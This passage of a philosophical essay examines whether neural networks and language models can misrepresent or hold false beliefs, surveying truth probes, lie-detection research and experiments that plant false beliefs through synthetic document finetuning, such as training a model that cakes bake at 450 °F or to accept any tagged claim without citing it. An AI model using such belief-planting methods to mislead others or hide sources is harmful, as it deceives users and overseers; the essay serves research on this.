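Mendelovici calls this reliable misrepresentation. A representation reliably misrepresents a property *P* if it attributes *P* to things, most or all of those things lack *P*, and it would make the same mistake again in the same circumstances. She compares it to an exam that gives a student nearly the same score each time but doesn't measure what it is supposed to. This differs from an illusion, which is an exception in a system that is usually right. GPT-5's repeated mistakes about altered illusions are also reliable,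 but it could still be right about most pictures.

Mendelovici uses the possibility that a state is always wrong as an objection to theories on which a state means what it detects or correlates with under certain favoured conditions. Such theories may allow occasional errors, and so avoid the disjunction problem. But they use the favoured conditions to fix the state's content, so the state cannot be wrong in those conditions. If those are the conditions in which the state is useful, no state can be both useful and always wrong. Yet someone who always misperceives their car as red can still find it in a car park by looking for red.

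Mendelovici's objection also applies to the idea that training fixes the content of a network's states. On this view, if a state helped the network give correct labels throughout training, its content depends on whatever made it successful, so it can hardly have been wrong all along. That seemed acceptable for the greenhouse unit that always reads two degrees too high, since we can say that it uses a different scale. If she is right, we shouldn't assume that we can always reinterpret a consistent error in this way.

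Map-like states leave more room for consistent error than single on-off units do. The invented network that puts town C before town B, for example, makes the same mistake every time it uses its map. If an on-off unit consistently responds to the wrong thing, it is harder to see why that counts as an error rather than as a correct response to something else.

### Right because of the grass

A network can also be right by what looks like luck. *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007), by the philosopher Ernest Sosa, uses an archer to explain what a lucky true belief lacks. A shot is *accurate* if it hits the target, *adroit* if it shows skill, and *apt* if it hits because of the archer's skill. If a gust of wind blows a well-aimed arrow off course and a second gust blows it back, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt. Sosa holds that knowledge likewise requires a belief that is true because of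 the believer's competence.

Suppose that every cow in a network's training pictures stands on grass and every horse stands on sand. The network could learn to label these pictures perfectly by responding only to the ground. It would then correctly label a new picture of a cow in a meadow "cow", but this would not show any skill at recognising cows, because it would label a cow on a beach "horse".

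The network succeeds in meadows because cows in its training pictures always stood on grass, so its success isn't luck in quite the same sense as the two gusts of wind. But the success still depends on an arrangement that the network doesn't track, which is enough to make the label inapt as an answer about the animal.

Whether the network's state is correct depends on its content. If the state means *grass*, it is true of both the meadow picture and an empty lawn, and the mistake is treating grass as a sign of a cow. If it means *cow*, it is true of the meadow picture but false of the lawn. Pasting the same cow onto different backgrounds would show that the label depends on the grass, but both interpretations predict that. It would be better evidence if the network also used the state to tell meadows from beaches, because *grass* would explain both uses and *cow* would explain only the labeling.

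The faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found help networks label ordinary pictures correctly, but nobody can see what the patterns are. They may come from the animals themselves, perhaps from some fine texture of the fur, in which case the networks have a skill that people lack. But if they come from something that merely tends to accompany the animals in photographs, the networks are detecting that instead of the animals.

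## Belief-like states in language models

A person can imagine rain or hope for it without believing that it is raining. A language model that processes the sentence "Canberra is in New Zealand" may likewise represent what the sentence means without treating it as true. A state can therefore have false content without being anything like a false belief.

### What belief adds to representation

A belief has a propositional content, the kind that a whole sentence expresses, as in the belief *that Canberra is in Australia*. Desires have such contents too, but they differ from beliefs in what ought to change when the content doesn't match the world. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. If both lists include butter but the basket contains margarine, the shopper should replace the margarine, while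 the detective should correct his list because it, like a belief, is supposed to match the world.

Language models may have both kinds of state. A state that makes "Sydney" the most likely next word is rather like an item on the shopper's list, because it directs what the model produces. A state that represents which city is the capital is more like an item on the detective's list. A probe that predicts the model's answer could be detecting either kind of state.

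Beliefs also combine with other states in inference and action. Someone who believes it is raining will expect wet streets and, if they want to stay dry, take an umbrella.

But people can also reason from things they don't believe. A detective may suppose for the sake of argument that the butler did it and work out what follows, and a child pretending to be an elephant acts like one. The philosopher Bernard Williams held that beliefs aim at truth, and used this to explain why nobody can simply decide to believe something. David Velleman argued that this aim separates belief from supposing and pretending. On his view, something has to regulate a belief so that it tends to be true, but this can be a mechanism in the mind rather than a conscious intention.

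In a language model, such regulation would have to come from training or from how the model responds to evidence in the prompt. This makes it hard to tell believing from supposing. A chatbot writing a detective story must treat the butler's guilt as settled for several pages, and the states that keep the story consistent may look much like beliefs.

### Behaviour and inner states

According to interpretationism, a system has the beliefs that best explain its behaviour. The philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald take this view seriously for language models. They ask whether a model is like a library, which only passes on what people wrote, or like a librarian. A model can introduce a new name for something and keep using it, even though no human writer has used the name that way, and this is a reason to doubt that the model is like a library. If simple beliefs and intentions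 best explain this behaviour, an interpretationist can attribute both to the model. The philosopher David Chalmers proposes a more cautious version of the view. He says a system has a *quasi-belief* if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer, and he leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are real beliefs.

Some experimenters also define belief by behavior. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) counts a system as believing a claim if it consistently behaves in accordance with that claim. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) similarly uses "believes" to mean that a model behaves as if it believes the claim.

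Interpretationism allows for false beliefs. If a model books flights to Sydney for people who want to visit Australia's parliament, the best explanation may be that it believes Sydney is the capital. But this false belief belongs to the model as a whole, and none of its internal states has to be false.

A chatbot's behaviour is also rather weak evidence of what it believes. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, point out that anything in a prompt can affect the answer, so no question can reveal what the model thinks independently of the conversation. Economists can pay people to report their beliefs honestly. For example, they can pay someone who announces a probability *x* for a claim 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − *x*² if it is false. A person who is 70 percent sure can then expect 79 cents for announcing 0.7 but only 70 cents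 for announcing 1. A model can't receive the money, and we have no clear reason to think it would care about it.

Researchers can read and change every number inside a language model, which they can't do with a person. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal state that marks sentences as true or false and that the model uses to generate text.

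### Four conditions and their tests

They propose four conditions for such a state to count as belief-like, and a state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

| Condition | What it requires | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right about things the model should know | Read the state for settled facts, such as which country Paris is in |
| Coherence | The state respects logic and meaning | Compare a sentence with its negation, or "the cup is to the right of the dog" with "the dog is to the left of the cup" |
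| Uniformity | The same way of reading the state works for every subject | Fit a probe to statements about cities and try it on numbers |
| Use | The state affects the output as a belief would | Push the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, and see whether the model now recommends a newspaper for a walk in the rain |

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy of belief-like states, even though individual beliefs can be false. They compare identifying a model's beliefs to interpreting someone who speaks an unknown language. We have to assume that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether there are chairs in the room, before we can discover that they are wrong about something else. True beliefs should also help explain why the model succeeds.

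Herrmann and Levinstein consider requiring only that the states be *reasonable* given the model's training. A model whose developers fed it lies would then have reasonable but terrible beliefs, like the victim of Descartes's demon. They find this requirement philosophically tenable but reject it because reasonableness is much harder to test than truth.

Uniformity is a practical requirement. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model that tracked the truth about cities and about numbers in unrelated ways would still have beliefs in some sense, but it would have no single representation that researchers could read for every subject.

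The use condition is the hardest to test, because a belief's effects depend on the rest of the system. For example, more accurate beliefs would help an honest model inform people, but they would also help a deceptive model mislead them.

### From labelled statements to truth directions

The first attempts to read beliefs from a model's states relied on one or two of these conditions and had difficulty with the others.

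In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell judged their probes by accuracy. They collected 6,084 statements on six topics, such as "The hyena has a freshwater habitat", and labelled each true or false. They then trained probes to predict these labels from a model's internal states on five topics and tested them on the sixth. When Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this with a larger model, LLaMA 30B, and an additional set of statements about capitals, their probes were right between 69 and 97 percent of the time, depending on the topic and the layer.

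The statements contained hardly any negations, so Levinstein and Herrmann added some, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Probes trained only on the original kind of statement correctly classified 81 to 83 percent of ordinary scientific statements but only 37 to 41 percent of negated ones. Training them on the ordinary versions of the same scientific statements and on 550 negated statements about companies raised their accuracy on the negated scientific statements to between 53 and 60 percent. Probes that had found a real representation of truth should have classified these easily.

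Burns and colleagues (2022) had already tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes pairs of statements that can't both be true, such as a sentence *x*⁺ and its negation *x*⁻. It trains a probe *p*, which gives each statement a number between 0 and 1, to lower

*L* = (1 − *p*(*x*⁺) − *p*(*x*⁻))² + min(*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻))²

The first term is low when the two numbers add up to about 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe could achieve this by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term is low only when one of the numbers is close to 0. If the two numbers are 0.9 and 0.2, the terms are 0.01 and 0.04.

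The formula doesn't refer to the facts, but Burns and colleagues reported that these probes often identified true statements more than 80 percent of the time, and did slightly better than the models' own answers. If so, some models may represent a statement correctly while giving the wrong answer about it.

When Levinstein and Herrmann applied the method to simple sentences and their negations, the error *L* was very low, but the probes were right only 50 to 57 percent of the time. In the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for sentences with one. The probe had mostly learned to detect negation, which gives coherent outputs regardless of which sentences are true. Burns and colleagues had included a step to prevent this, but it didn't work here.

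A better version of that step might help with negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann also object more generally that many properties besides truth satisfy the formula. For example, the probability that a statement is true *and commonly believed*, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, also equals 1.

The probe's numbers also don't measure how confident the model is. Changing a pair's numbers from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.99 and 0.01 lowers *L* from 0.16 to 0.0001, however unsure the model is.

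Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then tried a simpler kind of probe in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They subtracted the average internal state for false statements from the average for true ones, which gives a direction from false to true. They measured how accurately this direction separated true statements from false ones. As *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* describes, they also tested whether the model used the direction, by moving states along it to see if the model's own verdicts on statements would change. But the direction for statements about cities differed from the direction for negated statements about cities. One of their explanations was that the models had no unified representation of truth.

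Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler suggested in *Truth is Universal* (2024) that two directions together explain the trouble with negation. In simplified form, the state for a statement is roughly

*h* = *m* + *t* · *g* + *t* · *s* · *k*

Here *m* is an average state, *t* is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *s* is 1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction *g* represents truth in both kinds of statement. *k* also depends on truth, but reverses for negated statements.

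Suppose *g* has length 1, *k* has length 2, and the two are at right angles. A probe trained only on ordinary statements learns the direction *g* + *k*. Along this direction, after subtracting *m*, a true ordinary statement scores 1 + 4 = 5, but a true negated statement scores 1 − 4 = −3. The probe therefore misclassifies every negated statement, which may be why Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did worse than chance on negations. A probe that uses only *g* scores every true statement 1 and every false one −1.

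### Changes of layer, wording and conversation

Truth directions that handle negation still aren't universal. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that the directions vary greatly from layer to layer. They appear in earlier layers for factual statements and in later ones for reasoning tasks. Merely instructing a model to judge whether statements are correct also changed how well a probe generalized.

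The differences between layers may not matter much. A model might evaluate A and B separately before evaluating "A and B", so the result for the whole sentence would naturally appear in a later layer. Herrmann and Levinstein would still count such a representation as uniform if researchers had a rule for where to look. The effect of instructions is more worrying, because an instruction to judge a statement doesn't change whether it is true.

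Evidence is mixed on whether a model's internal states distinguish true from false statements regardless of wording. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained only on simple statements worked well on logical combinations of them and on questions with short answers. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reworded statements to look less and less like training text while keeping their meaning. It concludes that the difference between a model's states for true and false statements relies on superficial resemblance to that text. Both could be right, since a logical combination can keep familiar wording. But if rewording a claim changes a model's verdict on it, it is hard to say that the model has one belief about that claim.

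Another problem is that a probe with only two categories, true and false, has no way to mark a statement as neither. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) tested several such probes, including one based on Bürger and colleagues' method, on statements that are neither true nor false. The probes often confidently classified these statements as true or false. Probes with a third category did much better.

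*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) creates statements a model can't have a belief about by generating realistic names of cities and drugs and checking that nothing has those names. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) also uses places and medicines from fiction. A model may recognise these, although claims about them have no truth value in the real world, so a probe that only detects familiarity could classify the fictional statements as true.

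Conversations can have a more dramatic effect. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) studied a 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. The model answered 99 percent of general factual questions correctly with no prior conversation, and 11.8 percent during a game of "opposite day". A direction fitted only to ordinary prompts might represent the expected answer instead of the true one, so the paper fitted its direction to both situations. Even so, factual and non-factual answers about consciousness swapped places along this direction after a conversation about consciousness.

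After one of these conversations, about chakras (supposed centres of energy in the body), the model still answered 95 percent of the general questions correctly, but its score on questions about chakras fell from 77.8 percent to 0. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable beliefs have to be over time, although they suggest that new information in a conversation shouldn't generally cause a model to drop some of its beliefs. Perhaps the model changed its beliefs for bad reasons, as people do. But the conversation may also have led it to play a role, in which case the direction represents what the model is treating as true for the moment.

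### Ten mistaken beliefs

Even a direction that worked for every topic and wording might not represent belief. Suppose a model judges 90 of 100 statements correctly but wrongly judges the other 10 to be true. A perfect belief detector would classify those 10 as true, so it would be only 90 percent accurate when measured against the facts. But researchers usually train a probe on the correct labels, so it would be trained to classify those 10 as false.

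Suppose the probe initially tracks the model's beliefs and assigns 95 percent probability to the label that matches each belief. Its error, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct label, is about 0.07 bits for each of the 90 statements the model is right about and 4.3 bits for each of the 10 it is wrong about. Those 10 account for about 87 percent of the total error, so training pushes the probe to change its output on those statements.

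Whether the probe can correctly label the 10 statements that the model gets wrong depends on what else the model's states contain. If these statements are old wives' tales, the model may also represent their wording as typical of folklore. A probe could combine this with the belief signal and label all 100 statements correctly. Researchers would naturally prefer it to the probe that scored 90 percent, but it would misreport all 10 of the model's false beliefs.

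A sensible precaution is to train the probe only on statements that the model surely gets right, and then apply it to others. The correct labels then match the model's beliefs, so training doesn't penalize the probe for tracking belief. But the probe could fit those labels equally well by tracking truth, or anything else that coincides with both on those statements.

*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) tested similar probes on answers that models had produced themselves. The probes' outputs often didn't match the facts, but they helped predict whether a model would retract its answer. This makes sense if the probes were measuring the model's belief in its answer, since people are also more likely to retract answers they doubt.

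Research on lie detection often avoids the problem of false beliefs. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's *default belief* as what it consistently says as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. The paper asks the model each question five times and discards questions where the answers don't match the facts. This is reasonable for testing whether a model hides something it knows, but it leaves only cases where belief and truth agree, so the remaining questions can't show whether a probe detects belief or truth.

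### Teaching a model that cakes bake at 450 degrees

A more direct way to separate belief from truth is to give a model a false belief and test it with a truth probe. Wang and colleagues did this with a method called synthetic document finetuning. They described a world in which some false claim was true, then had a language model write documents from that world, such as news articles and textbook passages. In most of their experiments, they trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on 40,000 of these documents as ordinary text. One set recommended baking cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F.

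They measured the result with four tests. The first was a multiple-choice test of knowledge about the false claim, and the second was a multiple-choice test with the true and false versions as options. In the third, the model answered open questions about the topic. In the most demanding test, the model was given full descriptions of both versions and had to reason about which was more likely to be true.

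The method worked for all but the most implausible claims, and results on the last test got worse the more a claim conflicted with what the model had already learned. Wang and colleagues trained one model on documents in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but identified the true one when given both descriptions. A simple interpretationist would find it hard to say what this model believed.

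Wang and colleagues also fitted a truth probe by subtracting average states, as Marks and Tegmark had done, using 200 pairs of correct and incorrect translations between Spanish and English. It correctly classified about 95 percent of simple statements about cities and numbers. On the planted claims, it tended to classify the false versions as true and the true versions as false. The probe was fitted to correct labels and the facts hadn't changed, so it must have detected something that training can change, like a belief.

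Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, examined how deep such beliefs go. They tested 24 false claims, mostly on Llama 3.3 70B. They compared training on documents with putting the most convincing of 20 prompts before the conversation, and with editing the weights that seem to store a particular fact.

A deep belief should affect tasks that don't mention it. For the cake claim, the model had to write code for a smart oven and estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Prompting and training on documents both produced answers that fit the false claims, while editing the weights mostly failed to do so.

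The difference between prompting and training appeared when the researchers challenged the models. In one test, they told the model that its latest training contained something false and asked it to answer from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. The prompted models often gave up the claim, but the trained models usually kept it unless it was egregiously false. Longer reasoning made almost no difference in a smaller test on Qwen3-32B. In one case, the model wrote that 350 °F was the usual advice but still chose 450 °F.

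Yet when the planted claim was more plausible, an ordinary truth probe classified it as true and the real fact as false in prompted models, much as it did in trained ones. This kind of probe apparently can't distinguish a claim that a model accepts for one conversation from one it will defend. If belief requires more than going along with a prompt, the probe's result isn't enough to establish belief.

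Slocum and colleagues then did almost exactly what was warned against in the example of the 100 statements. They planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics without planted claims. They trained probes with the *correct* labels for 59 of the 60 topics and tested them on the remaining one. The probes classified most of the planted falsehoods as false, but missed all the false claims about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

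Slocum and colleagues warn that the probe may be responding to other traces of the training, so its result doesn't establish that the model internally represented most of the claims as false. They analysed one such probe and found that it responded partly to how normal a text seemed and to signs of a hypothetical scenario. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, which may have helped the probe pick out the claims. The planted true claims were meant to rule out such clues, but may not have ruled out all of them.

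Two probes can disagree about the same kind of planted claim because they were trained on different examples. The ordinary probe's training data included no falsehoods that the model accepts, and it classifies the claim as true. The other probe was trained on many such falsehoods, all labelled false, and learned to distinguish them from true claims. The ordinary probe is better for finding out what a model believes, even though it is less accurate about the world.

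Sutradhar and Roger trained a single model, based on Qwen3-8B, to accept any claim that appears in a special tag in its prompt. They generated documents about thousands of false claims and put the relevant claim before each document during training. They tested the model on claims it had never seen. On simple questions, it acted on the claim without mentioning the prompt 9 percent of the time before training, 65 percent after training on 100 claims, and 86 percent after training on 10,000.

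A model could score well on this test just by learning to play along without saying so. Sutradhar and Roger therefore looked inside the models with a tool called the Jacobian lens. For a state *h* in a middle layer, the lens uses a table of numbers *J* that approximates how the final state depends on *h*. It then converts *Jh* into words the same way the model converts its final state. This can reveal words that the model is disposed to produce but doesn't write. Sutradhar and Roger measured how strongly "false", "wrong", "mistaken" and similar words appeared while each model processed an answer that assumed the claim was true.

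These words appeared strongly for false claims in the original model, but in the newly trained model they were about as weak for false claims as for true ones. A model trained on documents about one false claim also showed little sign of rejecting that claim, but it still reacted to other false claims as false, so the training hadn't removed its reaction to falsehood in general.

This is better evidence than behaviour alone, but when a user pushed back, the new model still gave way more easily than models trained on one claim. In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded it for never citing the prompt as its source, even in its reasoning. It then scored higher on some tests, but they acknowledge that training a model on a measure of belief makes that measure harder to trust.

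### Truth, common opinion and what a speaker would say

The planted claims show that a truth probe's output can be factually wrong, but not that it tracks the model's beliefs rather than common opinion. When researchers train a model on 40,000 documents that assume cakes bake at 450 °F, they also make this a common opinion in its training text.

Levinstein and Herrmann list several properties that a probe could detect instead of truth, such as being accepted by scientists or believed by most Westerners. It is hard to keep all of these properties out of the training statements, because people can label a statement reliably only if its truth is fairly settled. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* concedes that its probes probably capture an overlap between fact and widely accepted opinion.

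Researchers could test whether a truth probe tracks a model's beliefs or popular opinion by writing documents in which most people accept a claim but the text explains why it is false. If the probe classified the claim as true, it would be tracking popularity, but popularity alone couldn't explain the probe classifying it as false.

Role-play provides some evidence that models distinguish truth from what a particular speaker thinks. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compared statements that people in a past era believed with statements that were false even by that era's standards. The direction that separates these two groups is nearly at right angles to the truth direction, so the model seems to represent what is true separately from what people of that time would have accepted. But the truth direction could represent what a typical modern writer would accept,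 and the paper acknowledges that its probes may track how likely or coherent a statement is.

A probe meant to detect truth can also end up detecting the answer that the model is supposed to give. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that the two can coincide exactly if the probe's training examples include only cases where the model follows its instructions. When the instructions later require a false answer, the probe's output may match that answer. The model may then seem to no longer represent the truth, although another probe could still read it from the same states.

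The evidence from prompts and conversations best fits the view that truth probes detect what a model is *currently treating as true*. In a neutral context, this usually matches the model's settled opinion, which mostly follows the text it learned from. But it can also be a supposition. To call the detected state a belief, we need evidence that it persists under challenge and affects the model's reasoning about other things.

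The false claim about cakes comes close. A model trained on this claim uses the wrong temperature in unrelated tasks and can stick to the claim after considering the usual advice. Truth probes also generally classify claims planted in this way as true. The false law of gravity is a weaker case, because the model recognises the true law when it compares the two. Even for cakes, we would still need to intervene on the model, for example by moving its state for the claim towards falsity and checking whether the code it writes for an oven goes back to 350 °F.

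## Whose standard makes the state wrong

A clock that stopped at three shows the wrong time for most of the day, but it is wrong only by the standard we set when we use clocks to tell the time. If nobody used them that way, the position of its hands wouldn't be wrong about anything.

Someone could accept every experiment on Othello boards and taxi routes and still hold that a neural network's inner state is wrong only because people wanted a different result. On this view, changing the state changes the output just as moving a clock's gear changes its hands. One way to test arguments for this view is to ask what they imply about animals and infants. A dog can surely dig for a bone in the wrong place, so an argument that makes this mistake impossible probably proves too much.

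### Borrowed meaning

The philosopher John Searle distinguished two kinds of intentionality, or being about something. A thought about rain has *original* intentionality, because it is about rain whether or not anyone interprets it. A clock face, a map or a sentence on paper has only *derived* intentionality, which comes from the people who use it. Searle thought the same was true of computers. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese messages by following a rule book for matching symbols. The man's answers may be perfect although he understands none of them, and Searle argued that a computer likewise only follows rules about the shapes of symbols. He thought that brains produce original intentionality through their biology, so his argument doesn't rule out original intentionality in animals.

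Derived intentionality fits a network's outputs better than its inner states. If everyone agreed that clocks should run an hour slow, a clock showing three would mean that it was four. We can't change what a state in the taxi network stands for by agreement. If Beckmann and colleagues had mixed up the labels of two intersections, the network's moves would have revealed the mistake. People set up the training, so any purpose these states have may come from outside the network. But the philosopher Daniel Dennett replied to Searle that our own inner states got their purposes from natural selection. If getting a purpose from outside made a state's meaning derived, the meaning of our own states would be derived too.

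*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* denies that a chatbot's sentences have any meaning of their own. If that is right, "Canberra is in New Zealand" isn't false when a chatbot produces it. The argument starts with an ambiguous word. Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", meaning the animal, but the thing in the window is a cricket bat. Most people would judge that she said something false, even if everyone around her took her to mean the cricket bat. What she said therefore depends on her intention. The paper extends this to all words, because any string of marks could belong to countless possible languages, and only a speaker's beliefs and intentions determine which one is being used. Those beliefs and intentions can be implicit, so a small child can have them.

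The paper argues that language models lack even implicit intentions. A model receives text as numbered tokens, gives "bat" the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the writer meant, and learns only which tokens tend to follow others. On this view, its output is like an ant's trail in the sand that happens to look like an English sentence, and readers supply the meaning.

Some philosophers reply that a photocopy of a book has meaning even though the photocopier intends nothing. The paper answers that a photocopier preserves a text someone wrote, while a language model produces new text. It also describes an imaginary language, English*, with the same grammar and word patterns as English but different meanings. A model trained on English* would end up with the same weights as one trained on English, so the paper concludes that the model isn't sensitive to meaning. This argument is good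 for training on text alone but weaker for fine-tuning by raters who check the facts, since raters who spoke English* would approve different answers.

The claim about "bat" holds only for the first step of the calculation. Later layers mix in information from the surrounding words, so the state at "bat" can differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. The paper also defines an implicit intention as just a connection from an internal representation to behaviour, so the later state could qualify if it represents the animal and helps to produce the sentence. The argument about outputs therefore depends on whether inner states represent anything, so it can't be used to show that they don't.

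In *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024), Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater object to a different idea, that a chatbot's false statements are hallucinations. They borrow the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech that is indifferent to truth, unlike lying, which requires the liar to keep track of the truth to hide it. They argue that a language model produces likely text by the same process whether the text is true or false, so the model hasn't misperceived anything when the text is false.

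They are right that a false sentence needn't come from a misperception, but indifference to truth in speech doesn't rule out false inner states. A salesman who will say anything to sell a car may still misjudge how far away the customer is standing. A healthy eye can also mislead in fog while working as it usually does. And frogs and newborn babies can misperceive things without caring about truth.

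### Is content only a description?

The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin hold that even in most animals, inner states have no content. They argue that neither correlation with something in the world nor biological function gives a state conditions under which it would be true or false. On their view, evolution can make a frog respond to flies and direct its behaviour at them without giving it a state with the content *there is a fly*. They think content arises only with shared public practices such as language.

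Hutto and Myin accept that this leaves infants and most animals without contentful states. Bielecka and Miłkowski, in *Representationalism and Rationality*, argue that some failures can't be explained without contentful states. For example, Alice waits for the 9:05 bus to her university, not knowing that the company cancelled it the day before. Waiting won't get her there, so either she is choosing irrationally or she has misrepresented her situation. She isn't irrational, so she has misrepresented it. The same reasoning applies to a dog that digs for a bone its owner has already removed.

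If burying the bone simply left the dog disposed to dig there, that would explain the digging, but not why digging made sense for a dog that wanted a bone. Some of the taxi network's illegal moves can also be seen as sensible, since they would have been legal at the intersection its inner state indicated.

Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, keeps talk of content but treats it as an addition to the scientific theory. One early stage of human vision, for example, calculates how sharply the light changes from point to point across an image. The theory proper consists of a mathematical description of this calculation and some facts about the normal environment. The mathematical description would be the same whether the mechanism were in an eye or an ear. A scientist who says that the mechanism represents the edges of objects is adding a *gloss*, which helps us see how the calculation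 lets an animal find its way around.

Egan imagines a device, Visua, whose states correlate with edges on Earth. A duplicate on another planet, where light behaves differently, has states that correlate with shadows. The two devices do the same calculations, but a scientist would say that one represents edges and the other shadows. On this account, misrepresentation is always relative to a task. In poor light, Visua may respond to a shadow as it would to an edge. It is still doing its usual calculation, but we call this a mistake because the calculation has failed to help the animal see what is there.

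If Egan is right, the horse unit misrepresents a cow at night only relative to the task of naming animals. But an error that is relative to a task can still be a fact. Whether a ladder is too short depends on the wall, but once we have chosen the wall, the answer doesn't depend on our opinion. Egan's examples are human vision and reaching, so her view gives no reason to treat networks differently from brains. We still have to say what selects the task, and teleosemantics offers an answer that doesn't depend on a scientist's interests.

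Crane (2015), in *The Mental States of Persons and their Brains*, discusses another objection, Bennett and Hacker's charge that neuroscientists commit a "mereological fallacy" when they say that a brain thinks or decides. The supposed fallacy is to attribute to a part what makes sense only for the whole animal. Bennett and Hacker follow Wittgenstein, who said that only a living human being, or something that behaves like one, can see or be blind. Infants and many animals meet this condition, but brains and layers of a network do not.

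Crane replies that we often extend a word beyond its original uses. People could not fly before there were aircraft and now they can, but "fly" hasn't acquired a second meaning. Dennett replies that a part of a brain can "sort of" believe something, much as a young child sort of believes that her father is a doctor before she knows what doctors are. He thinks we have to attribute such simpler states to the parts to explain how a whole person can believe anything.

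These replies show that it makes sense to say a part represents something, but they don't show that any part does. The objection is stronger against calling a unit a believer than against calling its state inaccurate. For example, a page of an atlas can put a town in the wrong place even though the page is only a part and believes nothing.

### Errors a system can notice

Fodor compared a frog with Macbeth. Macbeth can discover that the dagger that startled him isn't there, but a frog that snaps at pellets can't tell them from flies. Bielecka and Miłkowski report that the philosopher Mark Bickhard used this difference to require that any theory of representation explain how the system itself can detect its errors.

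Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, set out his reasons. Theories that rely on a state's history give it a standard that only an outside observer can know, and past events play no part in what the system does now. Jacobson, in *Anxiety about the internal*, uses a birthday cake to make a similar point. If the cake gives someone a rash, the cause is its ingredients, not its place in a social custom.

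Suppose a network estimates people's ages from photographs and labels a young face with painted wrinkles "old". Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya say that the network has made no mistake from its own perspective, because it responded to wrinkles that were there. By contrast, a person who mistakes a rope for a snake expects it to be able to move and bite, and can find out that it can't.

They designed a small network that can make this kind of discovery. One unit stands for salt and has links to two patterns, *tasting* with *salty* and *looking* with *white*. If the units for salt and tasting are active but the one for salty is not, an error unit becomes active and helps switch off the salt unit. Other error units respond when something is present that shouldn't be, such as a salty taste from something taken to be sugar.

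The circuit can detect only conflicts among its own states. If someone gives it a white, salty substitute for salt, nothing conflicts, so by its own standard it hasn't made an error. By that standard, its salt unit would represent any white, salty substance, which is how Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya describe it in one place. A conflict, like any failed prediction, also doesn't show which state is wrong.

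Bielecka and Miłkowski therefore require more than a mismatch. The system must also be able to detect its own errors. A Watt governor, the spinning device that regulates a steam engine's speed, closes a valve when the engine runs too fast. If the governor's parts stick, it cannot detect that it is responding to the wrong speed. Another controller could compare two independent speed indicators. If one gave 100 turns a minute and the other 140, the controller would have some information about whether its indicators were accurate, as well as about the engine.

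An ordinary image recogniser has nothing like this. The program that measures its errors during training is outside the network, which never receives the result as an input. Bielecka and Miłkowski point out that many trained networks have no way of detecting discrepancies while in use. They allow that a network might track its own accuracy if it keeps updating itself from failed predictions.

By Bickhard's standard, then, the horse unit can't be wrong about the night cow, even if training gave it the function of representing horses. The frog may not be wrong about the pellet either. The dog meets the standard, because it can find the hole empty and look elsewhere. Infants probably meet it too, since they look longer at events that seem to break their expectations, such as a solid object passing through a wall.

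Requiring a system to be able to detect every error would be too strict. Someone may die with a false belief about a great-grandfather that nobody could have checked. Bickhard's requirement is more plausible if it concerns a general ability to find and correct errors of some kind.

### Knowing what a mistake is

Donald Davidson, who invented Swampman, set a higher standard for belief. Suppose a man believes he has a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds no coin. Davidson held that the man can be surprised only if he realises that his earlier belief was false, which requires the concept of a belief, including the idea that a belief can be false. He thought that a creature without this concept has no beliefs, and that people acquire it only by communicating with others about a shared world.

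Davidson's account of belief excludes dogs, and infants who can't yet talk. Bielecka and Miłkowski cite Burge's criticism that Davidson makes thought too intellectual, and add that solitary animals learn from their mistakes without anyone to correct them. The dog at the empty hole has to register that the bone isn't there, but it doesn't have to think about what it used to believe. Even if Davidson is right about belief, his argument doesn't rule out states that misrepresent without being beliefs.

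The American philosopher John Haugeland thought that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn. On his account, a thinker's results are about real objects only if the thinker is committed to standards that those objects have to meet. A scientist who gets an impossible measurement, for example, has to check the instrument, then her technique, and perhaps finally give up the theory. Brian Cantwell Smith developed this idea in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He distinguishes *reckoning*, calculation with representations, from *judgment*, which requires a system to defer to the world when its representations and the world disagree, and to care about the difference.

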